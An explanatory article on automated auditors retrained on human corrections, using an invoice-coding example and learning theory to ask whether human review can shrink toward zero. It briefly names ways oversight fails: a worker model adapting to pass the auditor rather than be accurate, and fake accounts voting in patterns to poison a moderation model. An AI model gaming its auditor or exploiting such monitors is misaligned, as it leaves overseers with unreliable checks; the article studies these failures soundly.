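# Automated auditors trained on human corrections: can they make human review almost unnecessary?

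## What is a stack of automated auditors trained on human corrections?

A learning stack divides a task between AI models and people. One model, the *worker*, does the task. One or more other models, the *auditors*, check the worker's output. Human *reviewers* then check the outputs that an auditor flags, plus a few chosen at random. When a reviewer rejects or repairs an output, that *correction* becomes training data for both the worker and the auditors. People who build these stacks expect reviewers to have less to check after each round of corrections.

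Human checking is slow and expensive, and it does not get cheaper just because the models produce more. The details of the loop determine how much of this checking an auditor can take over and how many errors result. They are easiest to see in a numerical example of a single round.

### One week of invoices

Every invoice a business receives needs a code from its general ledger, the master record of accounts such as purchases, motor repairs and telephone. Financial reports and tax returns depend on these codes. Much of the coding is repetitive because businesses keep buying the same things from the same suppliers. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation*, Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan (2026) trained a small language model on real invoices from seven clients of a British accountancy firm. Across the 12 categories with the most examples, it chose the right code 96%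 of the time.

In a hypothetical example, software assigns expense codes to 100,000 invoices a week for many businesses, with the same 96% accuracy. The other figures in the example are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The worker goes first and assigns 96,000 right codes and 4,000 wrong ones. At this point, nobody can tell which are wrong.

The auditor then takes each invoice's text and proposed code and estimates how likely a reviewer would be to correct the code. It has no independent way to check whether the code is right. If a correction looks likely, or the estimate is too uncertain to rely on, the auditor sends the invoice to a reviewer, which is called *escalation*. It passes all other invoices, and their codes go into the books.

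| | Auditor flags | Auditor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| Right code | 4,800 | 91,200 | 96,000 |
| All invoices | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the auditor passes, here 800 of 4,000, or 20%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it flags, here 4,800 of 96,000, or 5%. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, more than half of the outputs sent to reviewers are correct, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones.

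Suppose a restaurant's director shops for home at a supermarket with the company's money. The worker codes the receipt as "Purchases", like hundreds of similar receipts, and the auditor misses the error. The sum belongs in the director's loan account, which records what a director and the company owe each other. Ceccherini and colleagues point out that invoices in these two categories can be identical. The correct category depends on who paid and whether the purchase served the business, but the receipt doesn't show either.

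An auditor might raise a false alarm about an electricity bill that the worker coded correctly. The supplier's vendor code (the number under which the business lists that supplier) changed last month, but the auditor's training data contain only the old number. A reviewer checks the bill, finds nothing wrong and approves it. Northeastern University's *Inside the Noise* (2026) lists changing vendor codes among the things that make real invoices hard to code.

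Reviewers also do *random audits*, in which they check items chosen at random, regardless of the auditor's verdict. At a rate of 1%, they select 1,000 invoices. About 80 of these are already on the reviewers' pile, and about 8 of the other 920 turn out to be misses. The audits catch few misses, but nothing else in the loop would show that there are any.

By the end of the week people have looked at 8,920 invoices. The *human workload*, the share of all items that a person checks for either reason, is therefore 8.92%. They have corrected 3,208 codes, and 792 wrong ones remain in the books. That makes a *residual error* of about 0.79%, the share of all items that are still wrong after every check. In general, let *e* be the worker's error rate, *m* the miss rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *r* the rate of random audits. Then:

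- escalated share: *s* = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*
- human workload: *s* + *r*(1 − *s*)
- residual error: *e* × *m* × (1 − *r*)

These formulas assume that reviewers are always right, as does the stack, which treats a reviewer's verdict as the correct answer. This assumption is optimistic for invoices. Northeastern University's *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) lists incomplete and inconsistent "ground truth" (the record of correct answers) among the difficulties of the task.

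Finally, the models retrain before the next week's invoices arrive. The worker learns from the 3,208 repaired codes. The auditor learns from all 8,920 verdicts, because it needs examples of what reviewers accept as well as what they reject. Parts of this loop are already in commercial use. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a Northeastern University article whose author works with the invoice-coding company PredictAP, reports that the company sends invoices to people when the model's confidence in the vendor, property or ledger account is low, and retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. The article also warns that a system that learns too quickly can overfit to oddities, including the reviewer's own mistakes, while one that learns too slowly makes people fix the same error repeatedly.

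Two more terms describe ways this arithmetic can fail. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than chance would produce. Suppose the firm adds a second auditor that also misses 20% of wrong codes. If its misses were independent of the first auditor's, both would miss only 160 of the 4,000 wrong codes. But the director's groceries look like ordinary purchases to any model that reads only the receipt, so the true number could be much closer to 800. *Drift* is a change over time in the task, the models or the reviewers' standards that makes earlier accuracy figures unreliable. If the finance department decides in April that late fees belong in a separate account, a miss rate measured in March is no longer reliable because the task has changed.

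### Many names, and an older idea

The arrangement has no settled name. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, describes a "data engine" in which people's accept-or-reject labels train "AI verifiers" and people repair what fails the check. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "data flywheel" for customer support at Airbnb, and *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) uses the same phrase for an assistant that serves NVIDIA's employees. Others write "human-in-the-loop". These terms don't always describe the same arrangement. In the Airbnb pilot, support staff rate the model's suggested replies while they serve customers, so the pilot has the retraining part of a learning stack but still keeps a person in every conversation, with no step that decides which items don't need one.

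The idea that a prediction could replace a human check is older than these systems. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called one version the "human in the counterfactual loop" (the text survives as *Human in counterfactual loop* on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles). Each time an autonomous system needs human feedback, there is a very small probability (Christiano's example is 0.001%) that it consults a person, who may answer long afterwards. Whether or not it consults anyone, the system predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction.

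For the invoices, 0.001% means one consultation a week. Since so few decisions reach a person, that person can spend hours on a choice the machine had to make in seconds. If the predictor is strong, any failure is either a wrong prediction or a mistake that would also have happened under human oversight. In this scheme, the system that acts also does the predicting, so there is no separate auditor.

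Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, applied similar reasoning to online discussion in *Applications of Security Deposits and Prediction Markets* (November 2015). He imagined a version of the forum Reddit where every upvote or downvote is a bet on whether a comment is good, and the commenter has to place the first bet. For 99% of comments, the betting affects only how prominently the comment appears. A panel of moderators scores the other 1%, and bettors gain or lose according to how well they predicted the score. Buterin also considered making review more likely for comments that attract more betting, so that the panel would spend its time on the comments with the most at stake. In a later write-up of the scheme, *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (DAOs are organisations that run on rules in software), a single moderator named Doug replaces the panel.

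Christiano (2016), in *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality*, replaced the bettors with machine learning. In this scheme, which Christiano called "virtual moderation", a trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments, and a model learns from those judgments to predict what the moderator would do with the rest, using readers' votes as evidence. Within a week, Dai (2016), in *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions*, proposed merging it with Buterin's scheme. The model would set the opening odds, people would bet against it where they saw a mistake, and moderators would review the comments with the most disagreement. This added escalation, as in the invoice example, to a process that had mostly relied on a lottery.

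Participants in the debate over virtual moderation also identified an attack. Someone with several fake accounts could vote in a fixed pattern on comments that the moderator was sure to hide. Once the model associated that pattern with hiding, they could vote the same way on any comment they disliked. Christiano conceded that the attack strengthened the incentive to post spam that is hard to detect, but thought that limiting new accounts or charging for them could contain the problem. Dai thought Buterin's compulsory first bet offered some protection because it works as a deposit that bad commenters lose.

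Ozzie Gooen described the most general form of the idea in 2018, calling it "prediction-augmented evaluation". In his example, Samantha is a trusted reviewer who scores research papers from 1 to 10 but cannot read them all. Other people predict her scores by assigning a probability to each possible mark. In a month with 100 papers, the predictors cover every paper, and Samantha then scores 10 chosen at random. After several months, outsiders can see which predictors to trust, and with enough data a model can start making predictions too. Because Samantha scores fewer papers, she can spend 40 hours on each instead of 4. Gooen noted that it might be better for her to check the most doubtful predictions than a random sample, but predictors would then have a reason to concentrate on the papers they expect her to pick.

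These shares (0.001%, 1%, 10%) illustrate a design, and none came from an experiment. In the schemes for comments and papers, only the predictor learns from the corrections. In a learning stack, the worker being inspected also retrains on the same corrections.

### Fixed checkers and ordinary training

Plenty of automated checkers learn nothing from being corrected. A rule that rejects an invoice whose lines do not add up to its total will keep making the same mistakes, however often people overrule it. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) covers a more sophisticated example, a system that translates mathematics into a form that a computer can verify. Its auditor agents work from human evaluation guidelines in their prompts. They make the simple fixes themselves and write analysis and suggestions for an expert on the hard cases, which reportedly reduces the expert's work considerably. An auditor can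 therefore save labour without learning from corrections. But a reviewer's correction does not by itself change an auditor that works from written guidelines. Such an auditor improves when somebody rewrites the guidelines or swaps in a better model.

Ordinary training on human ratings also differs in that people stop rating the model's work once it is deployed. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the usual workflow, in which developers collect and label examples, train a model and deploy it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, has often followed this pattern, with people comparing pairs of answers away from live use. The model can then fail if the live task drifts away from the examples, or if the model has learned a pattern that held only in the training set. Christiano's remedy is to label a random subset of live decisions,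 chosen only after the model has made them. If the model cannot predict which decisions will be chosen, the cases it trains on cannot differ noticeably from the cases it meets in use.

The boundary is blurry in practice, because many developers collect new ratings from time to time. A learning stack differs in that people keep checking its live outputs for as long as it runs.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

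Advocates of such stacks make two claims, the weaker of which is that the stacks reduce human work without reducing accuracy. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* says the share of invoices needing significant human work should shrink as the system learns, with accuracy preserved. The article gives no figures for this expectation.

The condition "at equal accuracy" matters because an auditor can also reduce human review by missing errors. In the invoice example, an auditor that passed everything would cut the workload from 8.92% to 1%, since only the random audits would remain, but it would leave 3,960 wrong codes in the books instead of 792. A report of saved hours therefore means little unless it also gives the residual error.

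The strong claim is that human workload approaches zero while accuracy keeps rising. For the invoices, this might mean that people make ten checks a week instead of 8,920, and fewer wrong codes end up in the books. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, quotes Christiano on a similar end point, at which "it's effectively just one machine evaluating another machine's behavior". Christiano was describing a chain of increasingly capable models, each helping people evaluate the next, and he worried that such machines might stray from human values along the way.

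There are reasons not to eliminate human review entirely. For invoices, Ceccherini and colleagues hold that regulation requires a human check at the end of the process however good the model gets. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano also kept the probability of consulting a person above zero, because an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is, and because the predictor needs some real answers to learn from. It needs many if it is weak and perhaps very few if it already understands people well. Neither reason requires consulting a person often about any single machine, since many machines can share one overseer's answers. Christiano pictured one person in charge of a warehouse of thousands of machines, carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

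## Why is human review expected to shrink toward zero?

According to the strong claim, people check fewer outputs each round and fewer errors get past them. The reasoning is that both models learn from every correction. The worker makes fewer errors, the auditor gets better at telling the remaining errors from correct outputs, and reviewers have less to look at. This argument needs six premises:

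1. The corrections are right. If a reviewer moves a correctly coded invoice to the wrong account, both models learn the mistake. (Whether reviewers stay reliable once errors become rare is a separate problem.)
2. The corrections cover the errors that occur. A wrong code that the auditor passes produces no correction unless a random audit happens to pick it. If the director's groceries always pass, the models may never see an example of private spending.
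3. The auditor generalises from the corrections. After a reviewer moves one plumber's bill from "Purchases" to "Repairs", the auditor has to flag the same mistake on another plumber's bill, without flagging every invoice for copper pipe.
4. The models do not share blind spots. The worker tends to stop making the easy errors first. If the auditor can't detect the ones that remain, the miss rate goes up as the worker improves.
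5. The worker does not adapt to the auditor. Training has to make its codes more accurate, which is different from making them more likely to pass.
6. The task holds still. A new tax rule can create errors that no past correction covers.

If all six hold, more corrections lower the worker's error rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate together. Human workload and residual error then both fall, and none of the premises implies a floor above zero. They also don't say how many human labels the improvement takes. (A label is a person's answer for one item, whether it approves the output or corrects it.)

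### Why a better worker is not enough

Leave random audits aside for a moment and assume perfect reviewers. The formulas from the first invoice example then give these figures for two hypothetical weeks of 100,000 invoices, one from early in a stack's life and one from later:

| | Early week | Later week |
|---|---|---|
| Worker error rate *e* | 5% | 2% |
| Miss rate *m* | 20% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate *f* | 10% | 3% |
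| Wrong codes flagged | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Right codes flagged | 9,500 | 2,940 |
| Invoices people check | 13,500 | 4,740 |
| Wrong codes that remain | 1,000 | 200 |

People check 8,760 fewer invoices in the later week, and three quarters of that drop comes from fewer false alarms. If the worker had improved but the auditor had kept its early rates, people would check 11,400 invoices and 400 wrong codes would remain.

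Rearranging the formula for the escalated share shows why:

*s* = *f* + *e*(1 − *m* − *f*)

As *e* approaches zero, *s* approaches *f*. With a perfect worker and a 3% false-alarm rate, people would still check 3,000 correct invoices a week. Improving the worker alone therefore cannot bring the workload to zero.

The firm could respond by making the auditor less strict, which lowers *f* and raises *m*. Once the worker's error rate is down to 0.2%, the firm could switch the auditor off. That would leave 200 wrong codes a week, as many as in the later week above, with no escalations. So a good enough worker can eliminate escalation if the firm accepts a fixed level of error. Under the strong claim, errors also fall further, so the firm has to keep the auditor, and *f* has to shrink along with *e*. For people to check only ten escalated invoices a week, *f* can be at most about 0.01%, or one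 false alarm per 10,000 correct codes. The 1,000 random audits a week are additional, and how far the firm can cut them depends on how precisely it wants to know its error rate.

If each round of retraining halved all three rates, starting from their values in the early week, then after ten rounds people would check about 15 invoices a week, and a wrong code would go undetected about once in a thousand weeks. This would fulfill the strong claim. But by then reviewers would find only about five wrong codes a week, compared with 4,000 at the start. The models would have to keep halving their errors with fewer and fewer corrections to learn from.

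### What each halving costs

In *active learning*, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which items a person labels. Its theory relates the number of labels needed to the target error rate, ε. If that number grows as log(1/ε), each halving of the error rate takes the same number of additional labels. If it grows as 1/ε, each halving takes twice as many additional labels as the previous one, and if it grows as 1/ε², four times as many.

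Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* uses the standard favourable case, the search for a cutoff, as its first example. Suppose a business records tools below a certain price as an expense and more expensive ones as a fixed asset, and the model has to find that price. It sorts 1,000 tool invoices by amount and sends the middle one to a reviewer. If that tool counts as an expense, so do all the cheaper ones, and the model next sends the middle invoice of the more expensive half. Ten labels are enough to find the cutoff among 1,000 invoices, and 14 are enough for 10,000. A model that receives labels for random invoices needs a number of labels proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε.

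Even at this rate, the workload would decline more slowly over time. If the labels come only from escalations, and escalations fall in proportion to the error, each halving of the workload takes about twice as many weeks as the one before.

The advantage can also disappear completely, even if every label is right. Dasgupta's counterexample uses points on a circle, but the same problem can arise with product lines. Suppose a supplier sells 1,000 product lines, each accounting for 0.1% of its invoices. All of them belong in "Purchases" except one, and nobody knows which. Checking a line that belongs in "Purchases" doesn't help people work out which of the others is the exception, so however they choose the lines, they have to check about 500 for an even chance of finding it.

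Dasgupta's general measure, the *splitting index* ρ, covers both cases. It is defined on pairs of candidate rules that differ on more than a share ε of the items, so the learner cannot safely keep both. A question "ρ-splits" these pairs if each possible answer would eliminate at least a fraction ρ of them. A good question eliminates half the pairs in the search for the cutoff, but only a fraction of about ε for the odd product line. Where ρ is low, some rules take at least about 1/ρ labels to learn, and Dasgupta's algorithm needs at most about *d*/ρ, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the family of candidate rules is.

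Many real tasks probably combine the two cases. For a variant of the circle, Dasgupta describes a learner that requests labels for random items until it has seen both kinds, then finds the boundaries between them by binary search. The random phase takes about 1/p labels, where p is the frequency of the rarer kind, and the binary search takes only log(1/ε). For a learning stack, this suggests that eliminating a kind of error can take few labels once somebody has found an example, but finding the first example of a rare kind still takes many. The second premise, that corrections cover the errors that occur, is therefore one of the harder ones to satisfy.

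Some of the human checks are needed to prove that a rule is accurate. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman showed in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning* that a learner can often find an accurate rule with a logarithmic number of labels, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule, even where proving its accuracy takes about 1/ε labels. If the supplier has no odd product line after all, a model that codes everything as "Purchases" is right from the first day, but showing that takes many checks. A stack may therefore reach high accuracy well before its owners have enough random audits to know it.

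### When the right answer is partly a coin toss

The logarithmic rate also depends on clean labels, meaning that identical inputs always get the same label. Business and private shopping can produce identical supermarket receipts, so their labels can differ even when every label is correct. A model that reads only the receipt can do no better than always choose the more common category, and it will be wrong on all the others. If 60% of such receipts are for the business, about 100 labels are enough to identify the more common category with roughly 98% confidence. If the split is 51 to 49, the same confidence takes about 10,000 labels, because each label is very weak evidence about the next receipt.

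Let ν be the error rate of the best rule the model can represent, and let ε now mean the *additional* error above ν that the firm will tolerate. In 2006 Matti Kääriäinen proved that for any family of rules there are data on which every active learner needs at least about (ν/ε)² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) strengthened this bound to *d*(ν/ε)². The following table compares how the three requirements grow, leaving out constant factors throughout and *d* in the last column.

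| Target ε | Price cutoff: log₂(1/ε) | Odd product line: 1/ε | Noisy labels, ν = 2%: (ν/ε)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 100 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 400 |
| 0.01% | 14 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

Going from 0.1% to 0.01% costs four more labels in the first case and a hundred times as many in the last.

A learner that gets labels for all *T* items typically comes within ε = √(*d*ν/*T*) of the best rule. Substituting this ε into the lower bound turns *d*(ν/ε)² into ν*T*. To do as well as that learner, an active learner may therefore need labels for a constant share ν of the items, however many there are. With ν = 2%, that is about 2,000 of every 100,000 invoices, up to a constant factor. Under favourable conditions, an earlier algorithm that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite needs about ν*T* + *d* log²*T* labels. As *T* grows, the second term becomes negligible relative to *T*, so the share of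 items that need labels approaches about ν.

This floor is less strict than it may look. The bound holds for the worst data, and ordinary invoices may be easier. A firm can also stop asking for labels once the remaining ε is too small to matter, although the error then stays at ν or above. The value of ν depends on the information the model is given. Adding a record of which bank card paid for the groceries may remove much of the apparent randomness, which more labels on the old receipts could not do.

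Early experiments showed much smaller savings than the exponential ones possible in theory. Beygelzimer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and it did as well with less than a third of the labels as with all of them. On five other standard datasets, their decision trees used between 40% and 82% of the labels, with error rates mostly close to those of full labelling. These were small models trained on modest amounts of data, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many labels current systems need.

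### Passing the hard cases to a person

A learning stack can also decline to answer and escalate, an option these bounds leave out. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) analyzes a learner that may abstain, where each abstention counts as an error of ½ − γ and γ is a small number such as 0.01. That is slightly less than the expected error of a random guess between two labels, which is ½. The number of labels needed then grows only as a power of log(1/ε), multiplied by factors that include 1/γ², even for noisy data. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models gives the true probability of each label.

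In the receipts example, the model now only has to establish that the split is close to even, not whether it is 51 to 49 or 49 to 51. It can then leave those receipts to a person. Zhu's algorithm abstains only on such hard items. This reduces the number of labels the model needs for training, but a person still has to check every receipt it abstains on. If 1,000 receipts a week are truly ambiguous, reviewers will see 1,000 a week for as long as the model lacks the information to tell them apart.

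*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) analyses a setting even closer to a learning stack, in which the learner finds out the right answer only when it escalates an item instead of answering. The algorithm keeps every candidate rule that it has not yet seen make a mistake. If all the remaining rules agree on an item, it gives their answer. If they disagree, it escalates with a small probability *p* and otherwise picks one of their answers. An unreliable rule typically makes only about 1/*p* mistakes before a random escalation exposes it.

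Gangrade and colleagues compare this learner with the best candidate rule that never makes an error and escalates whatever it cannot decide. Over *T* items, for any μ between 0 and 1, their learner can make about *T*^μ mistakes while escalating about *T*^(1−μ) more items than that rule. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of candidate rules, 100,000 invoices would lead to roughly 300 mistakes and 300 extra escalations at μ = ½, or about 18 mistakes and 5,600 extra escalations at μ = ¼. They proved that no algorithm can beat this trade-off in general, even when the items arrive at random from a fixed source.

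This supports one part of the strong claim. With μ = ½, both the mistakes and the extra escalations shrink as a share of all items, from about 0.3% over one week of invoices to about 0.04% over a year. But the extra escalations are only those beyond what the ideal rule makes, and the ideal rule may have to escalate forever. A rule that sees only the text of a receipt can avoid all errors on ambiguous receipts only by sending every one of them to a person.

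### A learner that asks less and less often

The most direct mathematical support for shrinking human review comes from *imitation learning*, in which a model learns to act as a person (the demonstrator) would. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner that starts with no knowledge of the demonstrator and can ask for help at any time. It has no separate training phase, and its surroundings never reset after a mistake.

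The learner begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior probability, and updates the probabilities whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it considers only the most probable models. A model qualifies if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. The learner takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any qualifying model assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the learner consults the demonstrator instead.

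Suppose the learner still considers two models of an invoice reviewer credible. For one receipt, the first model predicts "Purchases" with 90% probability and the director's loan account with 10%, while the second predicts 60% and 40%. The learner chooses each account with the lower of its two predicted probabilities, which is 60% for "Purchases" and 10% for the loan account, and asks the reviewer in the remaining 30% of cases. As answers come in and the credible models converge, the learner asks less often.

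Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of the learner asking the demonstrator a question tends to zero. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step *t*, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all steps is finite. The learner could still keep asking questions forever. For example, a probability of 1/√*t* satisfies the condition and would produce about 630 questions in the first 100,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million. The learner also comes to act like the demonstrator, and an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge.

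The guaranteed speed is far too slow to be useful in practice. The bound on the sum is |*A*|α⁻³(24/*w* + 12), where |*A*| is the number of possible actions and *w* is the prior probability of the true model. With 12 expense codes, *w* = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the bound is about 3 × 10²⁰. The firm processes about five million invoices a year, so it could ask about every one without getting near the bound. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence on α and *w* a weakness, and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

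The toy example went much better. The learner stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it chose among about half a million models of the agent. Across 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps (1.5%), and no client left. In most steps, though, no client wanted a recommendation.

Both the proof and the toy example assume that the true demonstrator is among the models the learner considers. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is infeasible in many contexts, and it could fail for invoices. Suppose every candidate model uses only the receipt, while the real reviewer also looks at the bank statement. The candidates might all come to predict that 5% of supermarket receipts belong in the loan account. The learner would then stop asking and put a random 5% there, which is the right proportion but mostly the wrong receipts. Its questions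 depend on disagreement among the candidates, so it cannot detect anything they all leave out, which is the problem of shared blind spots that the fourth premise concerns.

Later work covers tasks where a single mistake may be irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measured a learner by its total chance of avoiding catastrophe and let it consult a mentor. They found that in general a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. But the rate of asking can fall to zero, while the total risk approaches the mentor's own, if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a family of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense and if an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones.

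### Is there a minimum amount of human checking?

In a 2016 discussion of the proposals for moderating online comments, a user called Dagon replied to Dai's post, doubting that any solution could avoid "a lot more ground-truthing by trusted evaluators", meaning that a trusted person would have to judge many more comments. Christiano answered that there was probably no theoretical lower limit on the amount of ground truth required. Even a moderator who charged a very large sum per decision might be affordable, because the system might need so few decisions.

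Christiano thought a betting scheme would need real decisions by the moderator to move money from bad predictors to good ones. Those decisions would also show bettors how the moderator judges, though bettors might learn that in other ways. Another commenter thought even 100 to 1,000 trusted votes might be too few, but expected a blogger to be able to manage the total effort.

The theorems support each side under different conditions. When judgments are consistent and the task is favourable, the number of labels can grow so slowly that Christiano's expensive moderator is realistic. When judgments are partly unpredictable from what the model sees, Dagon's worry is justified, since Kääriäinen had proved a lower bound for that case ten years earlier. Neither result settles how much a predictor can have learned before it sees its first label. The bounds grow with the variety of rules the learner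 must choose between, and a model that has already learned how accountants think might have far fewer to rule out. It would then need fewer labels, but its prior learning would not help with a receipt that doesn't show who the groceries were for.

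## How do corrections become an auditor that decides what people still check?

The theorems above treat each correction as a single label. A real correction often contains more, but an auditor can learn only from what the firm records. Suppose a random audit picks the director's supermarket receipt, which the worker coded as "Purchases". The reviewer asks the director, learns that the food was for home and moves the sum to the director's loan account. This can leave four kinds of record:

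| Record | In this case | What it can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Accept-or-reject label | Reject | Whether a reviewer would accept the code |
| Before-and-after pair | From "Purchases" to the director's loan account | Which code is right |
| Explanation | "Food for the director's home, paid for by the company" | Which facts decide the matter |
| Written rule | "Send this client's supermarket receipts to a reviewer" | What to do with similar receipts |

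Labels alone can train an auditor, as they did for Meta's verifiers in SAM 3. A before-and-after pair gives the auditor two examples for the same receipt, one code to reject and one to accept.

Explanations and rules take extra effort. According to Northeastern University's article on invoice coding, free-form answers are easy to write but hard for a system to learn from. Multiple-choice questions make learning easier, but good options are hard to design. Some weaker signals require no extra effort from the reviewer. If an accountant spends a long time on one prediction, for example, it was probably doubtful.

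### Retraining the model or adding a rule

The firm can *fine-tune* the auditor on these records, which means training it further so that its weights change, or it can leave the weights unchanged and add a rule or a few corrected examples to the auditor's prompt. A rule takes little effort to add, applies from the next invoice on and is easy to delete. Fine-tuning takes many examples and a new round of testing. But a badly worded rule can affect every invoice it covers, whereas one odd receipt among thousands of training examples has little influence.

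*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, a 2026 paper, shows how quickly written notes can be reversed. A language model keeps notes on critiques of its writing, consults them before the next task, and rewrites a note when new feedback contradicts it. In one example, "avoid experimental language" became "embrace lexical anarchy". Rewriting a note is useful if the old one was wrong, but harmful if the critique was a one-off. An invoice auditor that kept such notes might start flagging every supermarket receipt after a single correction about a director's groceries.

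A simple safeguard is to test each new rule on cases that weren't used to write it. In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) had a language model turn examples and corrections into text-matching rules, then revise them where they failed. They tried this method on the task of finding personal information in court decisions. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine how much of the information the rules found with how often their matches were right.

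| | Dates, quantities and code numbers | Names, places and other information |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written in one go | 74.2 | 7.4 |
| Rules revised to fix failures | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Same, keeping only revisions that pass a test on held-out examples | 83.5 | 44.4 |

Without the test, fixing failures made the rules worse at the kinds of information they had already handled well.

Learning the rules took about 12 minutes and fewer than 20 calls to the language model. Applying them took 0.6 milliseconds per passage, compared with about 1.5 seconds for prompting a language model each time. But on full court decisions, 22 rules found 72% of the personal information, while a model fine-tuned on about 1,000 decisions found 92% and was more precise. For invoices, rules may therefore suit exact patterns, such as a changed vendor code, and fine-tuning may suit errors that depend on what the text means.

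*Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) investigates a method between these two. Training on human verdicts adjusts a short sequence of numbers placed before the model's input, without changing the model itself. A firm could store one such sequence for each client's accounting habits.

### An auditor that checks one suspected error at a time

A rejection label doesn't show where the error is. This matters little for an invoice with a single code, but a mathematical proof can run to many pages. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the auditor's job into finding possible errors and judging them.

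A "proposer" divides the proof in two, and each half in two again if it is long enough. It looks for errors in every piece and in the proof as a whole, always with the full text available. A "validator" then judges each suspected error separately, 16 times, deciding each time whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes for any one suspected error, and the system rejects the proof if that score reaches a threshold.

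Here the system discards the proofs it rejects, and experts review only those that pass. Rejecting a correct proof may lose a discovery, while passing a bad one only wastes an expert's time. Correct proofs are also rare in hard research, so a system that rejected everything would have high overall accuracy. Nie and colleagues therefore cap the share of correct proofs that the system may reject, at 5% in their main comparison, and then maximise the share of bad proofs it rejects.

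If *p* is the share of submitted proofs that are correct, *F* the share of correct proofs rejected and *D* the share of bad proofs rejected, the number of proofs that experts read for each correct one they find is

1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *D*) / (*p*(1 − *F*)).

Suppose 10% of the proofs are correct and the system rejects 5% of the correct ones. If it rejects 38.4% of the bad proofs, experts read 6.8 proofs for each correct one they find. If it rejects 89.6%, they read 2.0.

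In the invoice example, the more serious mistake is the opposite one, a missed error. People check what the auditor flags, so a false alarm takes a few minutes, while a wrong code that passes goes into the books. In both cases, the cap applies to the mistake that no person will see, so here the firm would cap the miss rate and then try to reduce false alarms.

Nie and colleagues tested the design on competition problems (Putnam100), AI-written proofs that experts had labelled step by step (Hard2Verify) and research-level problems (FirstProof-Eval). They used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate problems that a model can't reliably handle. The table shows the share of bad proofs rejected under the 5% cap.

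| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| Proposer and untrained validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| Validator trained on unaudited data | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.0% |
| Validator trained on audited data | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The proposer-validator split itself made a large difference on all three sets. Training the validator helped a lot on Putnam100, a little on FirstProof-Eval and not at all on Hard2Verify. On Hard2Verify, the untrained validator already caught nearly every bad proof in which the proposer had found a real error.

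The audited data consisted of 1,687 suspected errors. No suspected error in a correct proof can be serious enough to invalidate it, so the label is clear. In a bad proof, some suspicions are right and others are wrong, so a model, rather than a person, judged each one five times with access to a reference answer. Nie and colleagues kept a suspicion as a real error only if the model judged it serious at least three times, and discarded the rest.

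The gains from auditing were 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points. Putnam100 contains only 58 bad proofs, so the 4.8-point gain is about three proofs, and the other two gains are about one proof each. This is weak evidence for the plausible idea that the training data should identify the particular error. In the invoice example, a reviewer who rejects an invoice would mark whether the vendor, the property or the account was wrong.

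These figures are optimistic because the thresholds were set on the same proofs used to test the system. In a separate test, Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other correct Putnam proofs. The untrained version then rejected 45 of 58 bad proofs and 2 of 50 correct ones, while voting on whole proofs rejected none. With stronger models, the system also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions held after revision.

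### What "90% confident" means

The auditor decides whether to escalate each code based on its estimate of how likely the code is to be right. An auditor is *calibrated* if its estimates match how often the codes are right. For example, of the codes a calibrated auditor gives a 90% probability of being right, 90% are right.

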